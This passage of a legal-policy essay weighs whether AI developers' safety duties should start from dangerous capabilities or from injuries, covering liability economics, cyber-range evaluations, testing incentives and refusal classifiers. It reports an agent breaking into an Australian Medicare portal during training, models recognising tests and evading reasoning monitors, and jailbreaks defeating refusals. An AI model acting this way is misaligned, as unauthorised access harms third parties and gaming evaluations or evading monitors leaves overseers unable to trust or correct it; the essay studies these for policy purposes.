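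The election then gave Democrats control of the Senate, which changed who would lead the negotiations. In a letter of November 19, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) called for a "day-one plan" with outside evaluation of models and clear rules for holding companies accountable, but did not mention a duty of care. The next day, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up guardrails in the next Congress.

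### Design standards and disclosure rules

Suppose a developer tests its model thoroughly, publishes every result and keeps all its promises, but has promised very little. Its tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks, and the developer releases it with only a weak filter.

This developer could comply with all three state laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require developers to make disclosures and do what they said they would, and Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside check. Of the AI laws in force, only the EU AI Act could require the developer to improve the filter or restrict access. SB 1047 would have done so through its duty of reasonable care, and the Senate draft probably would too, depending on its definition of "reasonable". The American rules closest to the design defect test are still those for household products, which require manufacturers to consider alternative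 designs before anyone is hurt.

The state laws could still affect design cases indirectly. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary safety standards have some legal force in American negligence cases, and a published framework could have similar force. If one developer promises in its framework to stage access to models that can break into networks, the victim of a break-in carried out with a competitor's model could use that promise as evidence that the competitor could have done the same.

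## Should a safety duty begin with a capability or with an injury?

The case for capability-based duties has four premises:

- Some losses are bigger than any company could pay for.
- Some losses are permanent, so money paid afterward doesn't repair them.
- If many models share a capability, a victim may be unable to prove which one an attacker used.
- A developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

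If these claims are true, the threat of a lawsuit won't make developers careful enough, and by the time someone is injured it may be too late to prevent the next injury. The argument is strongest for enormous losses and much weaker when a company could easily compensate a victim who knows whom to sue.

### Losses that a company cannot pay

Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School made the standard economic comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four factors that determine which controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay in full, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. A frontier developer usually knows its model better than a regulator does, which favors liability. The chance that the developer couldn't pay, or that nobody would sue, favors regulation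 that applies before any harm occurs.

The mathematical version is in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends an amount x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best x for society as a whole minimizes:

x + p(x) × h

But the company can't lose more than its assets, y, and victims sue it only with probability q. If it has to pay for any harm it causes, it minimizes something smaller:

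x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is less)

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a model that could contribute to a $100 billion loss. Safeguards costing $300 million would cut the chance of that loss from 2% to 1%. They would prevent an average of $1 billion in harm, so they are worth buying. But the company can lose only $10 billion, so the safeguards would save it an average of $100 million (1% of $10 billion), and it does better by skipping them. If there is a 50% chance that victims will sue, the safeguards are worth $50 million to the company.

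A design defect test would help somewhat, because a company that adopts every reasonable safeguard generally isn't liable for the design. Buying the safeguards would then remove the 2% chance of losing $10 billion, which is worth $200 million if a lawsuit is certain. That still isn't enough to justify spending $300 million on them. Ramakrishnan likewise thinks a negligence standard reduces the problem but leaves it severe.

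The largest developers are worth far more than $10 billion, so only the very worst disasters would leave them unable to pay. But even a solvent company may not pay the full amount. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large losses because they consider it unfair or socially undesirable. Congress also limited liability for nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the industry has to pay for a radiation accident. Kierans and colleagues point out that this cap does not limit the accident itself.

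The prospect of ruin can also make a company more reckless. Suppose the $10 billion company learns that it will probably owe $15 billion for a disaster it has already caused. Its shareholders expect to lose everything anyway, so a rushed release with a one-in-four chance of earning $20 billion looks attractive to them, even if it is just as likely to cause a second disaster. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection" and worries that a developer in financial trouble would race even faster toward more powerful AI. Any form of liability can create this incentive. A regulator that can block the release could at least stop the gamble.

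### Permanent harm and missing evidence

Courts can award money for a death, but they can't reverse it, and they can't always prevent a repeat. If criminals use an open-weight model to shut down a hospital's network, a judge can order the developer to stop distributing the model, but existing copies will keep working. The last good opportunity to require a safer design for such a model is therefore just before release, when there may be no victims yet.

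Victims may also lack the evidence to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that when a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Ramakrishnan adds that a hosted model can leave a log of what each user did, while an attack with an open-weight model is harder to trace to that model. A developer worried about lawsuits could therefore have a reason to release a model's weights, even though that is riskier.

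Courts often relax the rules of proof when strict rules would leave a whole class of victims with nothing, so this premise is weaker than it looks. Ramakrishnan mentions the California case *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which concerned women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The daughters usually couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers according to market share. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. The court awarded full damages even though nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

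It's unclear how much these cases would help after an AI-assisted attack. Market share is a poor guide to who used a model that anyone can download and copy for free. Neither rule helps a victim who doesn't suspect that the attacker used AI.

### The case for waiting

A model that can break into networks usually causes damage only if someone has access to it, wants to attack a particular target, and has no equally good way to do so without it. A duty that depends only on capability would apply even if the developer let only a few trusted security teams use the model.

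Lawmakers would also have to decide which capabilities should trigger the duty. Ramakrishnan compares the ability to carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure without help, the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, and the ability to find flaws in simple code. He sees no deep distinction between them beyond how much harm each is likely to cause. He was arguing against strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" capabilities, but the same difficulty affects any duty triggered by a capability. Whoever draws the line has to estimate risk with less evidence than a court would have after an injury.

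Regulators may estimate risk badly. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows the average risk but not each company's own risk, so it must set one standard for all of them. Suppose half of all developers have models that could cause $20 million of harm in an accident, and the other half have models that could cause $180 million. A standard based on the $100 million average makes the safer half spend too much on precautions and lets the more dangerous half spend too little. Liability avoids this error if each developer knows its own risk and can pay for the harm.

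Frontier AI developers may not know the risks of their models, since they are often surprised by what the models do. Shavell finds that regulation can correct companies that underestimate a danger when the regulator knows something about the risk that they don't. An intelligence agency that tracks criminal hackers might be in that position.

Acting early can also deprive people of useful knowledge. A developer that has to pay whenever someone misuses a certain kind of code will be tempted to stop its model from writing that code for anyone. Most of the benefit goes to the public and the many people who would use the code well, so the developer has too little reason to preserve it. Ramakrishnan makes this argument against strict liability, and a badly drawn capability rule would have the same effect. He thinks releasing the weights of a model with strong hacking skills could sometimes do more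 good than harm, because defenders and independent safety researchers could use it too. He cites a 2024 statement by the US cybersecurity agency that security specialists generally think open security tools help defenders more than attackers. This may not hold for AI models, and Ramakrishnan treats their effect on this balance as an open question.

Large incumbents may also gain from early rules. A $20 million testing program is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could put a startup out of business. Large companies can also lobby the regulator that writes the rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law may be harder to capture because many courts in different states decide the cases, although industries have long lobbied legislatures to limit tort claims. The American state laws exempt startups from most duties, but a small company's dangerous model may then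 not be covered.

Finally, courts work with facts that a regulator can only predict. After a break-in, a jury can hear which safeguard failed, what the intruder did and what the damage cost. Lawsuits can also bring out internal documents, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls.

Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take years or even decades, and that most viable claims settle first, which leaves other companies without a precedent to follow. By the time a court decides what safeguards a model should have had, the model may no longer be in use.

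### Marginal risk

Critics of capability thresholds often say that legal duties should depend only on the marginal risk a model adds. Suppose criminals attempt 100 serious network break-ins a year, and 30 succeed with existing tools. A new model raises that number to 35, so it adds only five successful break-ins, even though it might be able to carry out all 100 in a laboratory. If there had been no comparable tools and only five attempts would have succeeded without the model, it would have added 30. A capability threshold treats both cases the same because the model's capabilities are the same in each.

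The objection becomes stronger as a capability spreads. Ramakrishnan quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that other companies would soon have models as capable as Anthropic's newest hacking model, and that open-source Chinese models would catch up within a year and a half. A threshold set for the first such model would eventually cover many models that give criminals almost nothing new.

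Supporters of capability triggers can fairly reply that the baseline moves. If each new model is compared with the previous one, ten releases that each add five successful break-ins take the total from 30 to 80, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. The choice of comparison model also matters because a rival's hosted model with strong filters isn't a real substitute for an open-weight model without them, even if both get the same score on a hacking test.

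They can also point out that marginal risk is hardest to estimate for the first model with a dangerous skill, which probably adds the most risk, because there is no record yet of how criminals would use it. A developer that has to act only after someone demonstrates marginal risk may wait until injuries provide the evidence.

The design defect test also makes a marginal comparison, between the model with a safeguard and the same model without it. Other models matter because an intruder whom one model refuses may switch to another. Suppose three developers all leave out the same filter. Each can argue, perhaps correctly, that adding it would only have sent intruders to the other two. If all three added it, many of the attacks would fail. A regulator can require the filter from all three, whereas a court usually considers only the developer in front of it. This is one of the better arguments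 for acting before an injury, and it doesn't depend on whether companies can pay damages.

### Chatbot suicides

The suits over suicides after long conversations with chatbots fit a capability trigger poorly, because the plaintiffs complain about how a chatbot tends to behave rather than what it can do. Practically every chatbot can hold a warm and persuasive conversation, so a trigger based on that ability would cover the whole industry. A trigger based on hacking or weapons skills would miss these deaths.

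By Shavell's criteria, waiting for an injury works relatively well when a chatbot may have contributed to a suicide. A large developer can afford to compensate the family, and the family may find the conversations on the user's phone. Proving that the chatbot caused the death can still be difficult, particularly if the user was already ill. Ramakrishnan would make these suits easier by treating a model's active encouragement of suicide as a malfunction. A plaintiff who showed such encouragement could then reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

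The drawback of starting a safety duty with an injury is that someone has to be hurt first. A law could instead start the duty when testing reveals a harmful tendency, for example if a model keeps agreeing with a simulated user who describes paranoid beliefs. But this would be an addition to a capability trigger, and lawmakers who thought only about dangerous skills would probably leave it out.

### The Medicare breach

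In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent tried various techniques to get the information and gained access to some non-public files. As of late September there was no evidence that it had accessed anyone's personal information.

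The breach happened before any release, during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that the model lacked the safeguards used on public products. OpenAI said it learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing "misaligned model activity". It told the government on September 10, in an email to a general mailbox.

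To prevent this kind of breach, a developer would have to test its models, and restrict what they can reach, before connecting them to the open internet. A duty that began with tests before release would have come too late, because the agent was already on the internet during training, and one that began when the developer learned what its model had done would have come two months late.

Harm-based liability doesn't do much better. If a similar breach happened in the United States, the victim might have no tort claim. Ramakrishnan discusses a model that repeatedly gets into someone's database, causing no tangible damage but forcing the owner to spend heavily on investigating. He thinks a person who did this could be violating federal computer crime law, but current tort law offers the owner no compensation. Product liability would also be a poor fit, since the developer hadn't sold the model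 or released it to anyone.

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the government's response in *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents. One recommendation was to consider a rule that AI safety problems, including misaligned behavior, be reported by a deadline. The government is also weighing a criminal offense of "failure to prevent" and plans a dedicated AI regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A reporting rule would still start with an incident, but it wouldn't require anyone to prove an injury.

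### Early precautions and later compensation

An intermediate position is to use both events for different purposes. A dangerous capability would start a duty to investigate and reduce the risk, and an injury would start the right to compensation. For the model that can break into networks, it could work like this:

1. The developer tests the model before giving it internet access or releasing it, and finds the skill.
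2. It investigates who could use the skill, what they could already do without the model, and which safeguards would prevent the most harm.
3. It adopts the safeguards that the design defect test would require.
4. If someone is injured anyway, the victim can sue, and the developer's investigation becomes evidence about whether its design was reasonable.

This arrangement answers part of the marginal risk objection. A capability would be enough to require an investigation, which is fairly cheap, but whether the developer had to adopt expensive safeguards would depend on how much harm they would prevent. The developer would have to test the model before knowing whether it was dangerous, since otherwise it could avoid the duty by not testing.

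Shavell's model supports combining regulation with liability in many cases. The threat of liability pushes companies with above-average risks to do more than the legal minimum, so the regulator can set that minimum lower than it would alone, which reduces the burden on safer companies. But if companies have too few assets or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing, and regulation has to provide all the incentive. For a $100 billion disaster, most of the incentive would come from a duty that applies before any injury, while for a single break-in whose damages a solvent company could pay, the threat of a later lawsuit could contribute much more.

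In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is harmed, with independent experts or officials checking their work.

He also suggests ways to make the later lawsuits encourage earlier care. A developer that caused harm could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for such harms or hadn't hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the developer had left out a precaution that a comparable developer was using and that might have prevented the disaster. This last idea resembles the reasonable alternative design requirement.

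Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties alone would be enough, because a company's own investigation can still hurt it in court and may even expose it to punitive damages. A developer that expects this will prefer vague reports and narrow tests. Outside evaluators with a legal right to examine the model would make that strategy harder, but they would need enough access and expertise to notice what the developer had chosen not to test.

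## Can testing a model count as part of a safer design?

Testing alone is not a reasonable alternative design in the usual sense, because it doesn't change the product the way adding a blade guard changes a saw. A developer that tests its model and then releases it unchanged has released the same product it would have released without testing. Test results can still determine the outcome of a design case, because they may show what the developer knew about a danger and how much a safeguard would have reduced it.

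### How a capability evaluation works

The simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into is called Zero Energy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published an unusual amount about how it ran this test, so the test is a good example of the usual steps.

1. Choose a threat. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit its own way into a company network whose design security specialists had reviewed.
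2. Build tasks that stand in for the threat. This took five months, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The models had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for a fictional company's research systems.
3. Draw out the model's best performance. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards and supplied a computer with standard hacking software. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.
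4. Compare the result with a baseline. Ideally the baseline is people doing the same task without the model. AISI used an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.
5. Set a threshold, preferably before seeing any results. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person has given it only a general goal.
6. Decide whether to release the model, and with which safeguards. This decision belongs to the developer, not the tester. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published the model's safety report, or system card, on November 17.

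The third step causes the most trouble because a failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Suppose a model can complete an attack one time in ten. A tester who makes ten attempts has about a 35% chance of seeing no successes, and may conclude that the model can't do it. A criminal who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. At $168 per attempt, those 20 attempts would cost $3,360.

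Success is much better evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra got into this network on all 12 of its runs, a result with less than a 5% chance if its true success rate there were below about 78%.

### What a test can prove in court

Ramakrishnan thinks design defect law handles testing badly. In one of his examples, a developer gives its model faultless instructions but tests it too little, and so misses a dangerous tendency that emerged in training. The complaint is about the testing, but under California's jury instruction on design, jurors consider the cost and disadvantages of "an alternative design", which is at best an indirect way to judge how much testing the developer should have done. Under the state's negligence instruction, they simply consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

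Catherine Sharkey, another tort scholar, has argued that plaintiffs can use choices such as testing to support a product liability claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but worries that jurors will misjudge those choices if they have to think of them as design. Legislators could remove some of this awkwardness by defining design to include testing, as the AI LEAD Act would.

Without such a law, the plaintiff's best approach is probably to name the change that a proper test would have prompted. She would argue, for example, that the safer design was the same model with a particular filter, and use the testing as evidence.

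A developer's own tests can show that it had notice of a danger, meaning that it actually knew. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level. After publishing that, the company could hardly claim that it had not suspected the danger. If it released the model without serious protection, the same statement could support punitive damages, which punish a defendant for consciously ignoring a serious risk.

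Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer would have expected, so tests of other companies' models count too. A developer with a model about as good at hacking as Astra would now struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable, even if it had never run a test. That argument would have been stronger before December 2026. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", and if the people who built the network were surprised, a developer might reasonably have been surprised too.

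Tests run with and without a safeguard can also measure what the alternative design would have achieved. If a model gets into the network in 12 of 12 runs without a filter and 3 of 12 with one, the plaintiff has the kind of evidence missing from the stepladder cases that failed. AISI tested only with the safeguards off, so its results provide only half of this comparison.

Finally, testing can be a duty in itself. The EU's AI Act already requires it for some models, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would have courts consider whether the testing was adequate. In an ordinary negligence case, jurors could decide that a careful developer would have run a test that the defendant skipped. The plaintiff would still have to prove that skipping the test caused the injury.

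### Would the test have changed anything?

A plaintiff who complains about a missing test has to show that the developer would have released the model differently, or not at all, if it had run the test. Ramakrishnan discusses this problem in response to Gabriel Weil, a law professor who considers it a reason to prefer strict liability for AI. Weil argues that models are so opaque that plaintiffs often won't be able to connect the lack of testing to the behavior that hurt them.

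A plaintiff can lose even if each step in her causal argument is more likely than not. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the test would have revealed the danger, a 70% chance that the developer would then have added a safeguard, and a 70% chance that the safeguard would have stopped this break-in. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39%. She normally has to show more than 50%, so she would lose.

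Besides the cases on the drug DES and the drowned sailor, Ramakrishnan gives several examples of courts relaxing the usual proof.

- Some courts presume that people heed warnings. A plaintiff who didn't receive an adequate warning then doesn't have to prove that she would have read and obeyed one.
- In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital mistakenly prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.
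- In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in a lifeguard's absence. Nobody saw what happened. California's supreme court made the motel prove that its violation was not the cause.

*Haft* may be the most useful of these cases when a developer has not run a safety test. A lifeguard might have saved the swimmers and would also have been a witness. Similarly, a capability evaluation might have prevented the injury and would also have produced the evidence the plaintiff now lacks. It seems unfair for a developer to benefit from the absence of evidence it should have created.

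Courts could also adapt the presumption about warnings by presuming that a developer would have acted on an alarming test result unless the developer proves otherwise. This has some factual basis, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release while it strengthened protections. A developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had released an earlier model despite similar results, though few companies would want to present that evidence to a jury.

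Ramakrishnan adds that jurors usually return a single verdict covering both carelessness and causation, and that judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. This makes Weil's problem less serious than it looks from the arithmetic, although it's hard to predict how lenient a given judge will be.

### What the network tests show and miss

The Astra results would be strong evidence of notice, but much weaker evidence of how much harm to expect. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives some of the reasons. The test network had automated protection on its machines but nobody to respond to an alarm. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. It also hadn't installed the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which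 is unusual for a real company.

A misconfigured router gave the models their head start. It let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the ones exposed to the outside. A developer's lawyer would emphasize this.

Other conditions may have made the models look less capable than they are. AISI noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could improve the results. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which a court would want to know if a criminal had used one. Some errors therefore overstate the models' capabilities and others understate them, and nobody can say which are larger.

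Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a second measurement. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tested the models on challenges built on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). This supports AISI's finding of a large jump, and Irregular's challenges don't have the faulty router that AISI's test had, but neither test measures marginal risk.

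### A trial with beginners in a biology laboratory

The best way to measure that is to give some people a model, withhold it from others, and compare how they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and let the other 77 also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which would normally block some answers, were not enabled.

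Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). At the time, leading models were beating experts on written tests of similar knowledge. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The models may still have helped. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where values below 1 mean that AI made success less likely.

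Both sides in a lawsuit could use these numbers. The developer would argue that its model made no significant difference to whether people finished. The plaintiff would argue that, with only nine people finishing, the trial was too small to detect a modest effect or rule out a doubling. This uncertainty would hurt the plaintiff in a state that follows section 2(b), but it would hurt the developer in California. The trial is also poor evidence about newer models, which are much more capable than those of mid-2025.

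Under a capability-based duty, a high score on a written test shouldn't by itself require a developer to adopt costly safeguards. But running an eight-week laboratory trial before every release would be slow and expensive, and by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had already replaced the models in the study. Lawmakers will probably have to accept cheaper tests that measure the danger less accurately.

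### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen once sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model could in principle do something similar without anyone programming it to. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes the card as also finding that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings matter because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether it has recognized a test.

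A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it usually does. But if it behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, tests of its tendencies will be too reassuring. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately failing, though this is less of a worry for a result like Zero Energy, where the models succeeded.

In the Raine case, which concerns an earlier model, OpenAI has argued in its defense that the model passed its safety tests. That defense would be weaker for a developer that has warned in its own report that its model often recognizes tests, because a plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have disguised the tests better or relied less on the results.

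Another difficulty is that abilities can appear suddenly. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in another post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

If he is right, a duty that begins only when a test shows a dangerous capability may begin too late. One response is to start the duty when a developer can't rule the capability out, as OpenAI did with Astra. This would cover more of the dangerous models, but a developer would also have to take precautions with some models that later turned out to be harmless.

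### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan argues that liability, which is supposed to make companies careful, also discourages them from finding out what could go wrong. A test that reveals a danger gives a future plaintiff evidence that the model could have caused her injury and that the developer knew of the danger. Makers of chemicals and drugs have the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators often require them to test or to report hazards. American AI developers face much less regulatory pressure. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because so much of the expertise is inside the companies that the rest of society depends on them to discover the risks.

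Suppose a developer suspects a 10% chance that its model will contribute to a $200 million injury. Testing would show it how to prevent the injury with a safeguard that costs $15 million. The safeguard is worth buying, since the expected harm is $20 million. For simplicity, assume the test itself costs nothing. The developer has three options:

| What the developer does | If the injury happens | Expected cost to the developer |
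|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | Victims win half the time, because they can't always prove that a test would have mattered | 10% × 50% × $200 million = $10 million |
| Tests and adds the safeguard | The safeguard prevents it | $15 million |
| Tests and releases the model unchanged | Victims always win, and punitive damages double the award | 10% × $400 million = $40 million |

The developer's cheapest option is not to test. The large penalty for ignoring a known danger is meant to make the developer fix it, but in this case it leads the developer to avoid finding out about it.

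Real companies also have reasons to test. They want to avoid harming people and protect their reputations, and a good record of testing helps show reasonable care. Frontier developers already publish alarming results about their own models. But a developer could still test enough to look responsible while avoiding the tests most likely to produce bad news.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability wouldn't solve the problem. The developer would have to pay even if it had been careful, but evidence of causation would still count against it, and proof that it knew about the danger could still lead to punitive damages. Legislators could abolish punitive damages, but he thinks the drawback would be too great, since ordinary damages alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

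### Possible remedies

Making causation easier to prove would give developers more reason to test. If victims of an untested model won 80% of the time instead of half, not testing would cost the developer $16 million, and the developer would do better to test and add the safeguard.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill includes a similar measure, which lets courts hold missing test records against a developer. This makes it risky for a developer to destroy a bad result. It is less clear that the measure would help when the developer never ran the test. However, the bill also requires records "sufficient to establish" how the developer tested, and a developer that didn't test would have none.

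The inference also applies only to the factors that determine whether the model was defective. It could help prove that the testing was inadequate, but it wouldn't establish that better testing would have prevented the injury, which is harder to prove. And a developer that knows a jury may read its records years later has a reason to write them cautiously.

The extra damages that Ramakrishnan suggests for failing to investigate would address the problem more directly. In the example, a penalty of more than $100 million would make testing cheaper than not testing. But the penalty only works if someone is injured, sues and wins. It also invites hindsight bias, since almost any test looks necessary once the danger it would have revealed has hurt someone. Courts would need to judge the testing program by what the developer could have known when it planned the tests.

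A different approach is to keep candid test results out of court. American law does this in a few other fields. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. Since 2005, federal law has protected the safety analyses that hospitals share with patient safety organizations, though not patients' medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of a dangerous capability but leave the raw logs available to victims.

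In the example, such a rule would remove the reason not to test but would not make the model safer. If victims couldn't use the results, releasing the model unchanged would cost the developer $10 million whether or not it had tested. The developer would still save $5 million by leaving out the safeguard, and victims would lose their best evidence of notice. Protecting the results therefore makes sense only if they go to someone who can require the safeguard, such as a regulator.

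Independent testing avoids much of this problem. If an outsider tests the model and reports a danger, the developer knows about it and must choose between spending $15 million on the safeguard and accepting an expected loss of $40 million.

It is hard to find testers who are independent enough. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading testing organizations and make up much of their staff. He thinks many of them probably still own shares in those companies. Testers also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and a developer may not invite back a tester that embarrasses it. A legal right of access would end this dependence, but there would still be a shortage of experts without ties to the industry.

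A government tester such as AISI has fewer of these conflicts, but it also needs enough time. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before OpenAI published the system card. OpenAI had separately concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, but if AISI's result had been the only warning, four days would have left little time to design and check a new safeguard. A duty to use outside testers would therefore need to specify how long before release they get the model and what they may examine.

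## Do refusals, filters and access limits count as a reasonable alternative design?

A filter around a hosted model is much like a blade guard on a saw. The developer adds it to an existing product, most users still get what they paid for, and an expert can test the product with and without it. Refusal training also fits the design test fairly well, since it is a choice about how to make the model. Limiting a model to vetted users fits less well, because it restricts who gets the product without changing the product itself.

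### Refusal training

To train a model to refuse harmful requests, a developer assembles harmful and harmless requests and shows the model a good response to each. The developer then usually applies reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for declining the harmful requests and for helping with the others. Without the reward for helping, the model would learn to decline almost everything. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the company's written safety rules before it answers.

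Refusals are almost certainly feasible, because the major developers already train their models to refuse and a refusal costs no more to produce than an answer. It is less clear how much harm refusals prevent, because people get around them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a Claude model with jailbreaks seeking chemical weapons information. With no safeguards beyond its training, the model refused only 14% of them. GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate for disallowed hacking requests isn't comparable, because it comes from different attacks.

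A plaintiff will therefore argue that the model's refusals failed too easily, as Adam Raine's parents do, and that the developer should have added another safeguard for when they failed. She will seldom need to argue that the developer should have trained the model to refuse.

### Classifiers that check inputs and outputs

The usual second layer is a classifier, a separate and typically smaller AI model trained to detect harmful text. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, began with a written list of rules that they called a constitution. It permitted explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. They had a model write examples of permitted and prohibited conversations, then rephrased and translated these to cover more ways of asking. They trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's request, and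 the other checks the answer as the main model generates it and can stop it before it is finished.

With both classifiers running, the system refused more than 95% of the jailbreaks. It also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and needed 23.7% more computing power.

Anthropic had separately offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all harmful requests in a subject. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found one. But the prototype refused far more requests than the later version. The best results on security and on refusals therefore come from different systems, and a plaintiff can't simply combine them.

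A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, largely removed the objection about computing costs. Their newest system starts with a very cheap check of the main model's internal activity and sends only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier. That classifier looks at the request and the answer together. They compared four designs:

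| Safeguard | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 28 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
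| Internal check first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

If the older design adds about 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the newest one adds less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% in their own measurements, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. The security gain is uncertain because, even if the newest system were no better than the oldest, testers making 198,000 attempts would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious weakness.

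Even so, this evidence could help a plaintiff because it shows that several versions of a safeguard have been built and tested in much the same way, and it reports the computing cost of each. A developer that now left such a filter off a hosted model could hardly defend the omission by citing computing costs.

It would have a better defense in a hacking case, because all of these figures concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Programmers routinely ask about security flaws for legitimate reasons, while few people have an innocent reason to ask for help making a nerve agent.

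### Official tests

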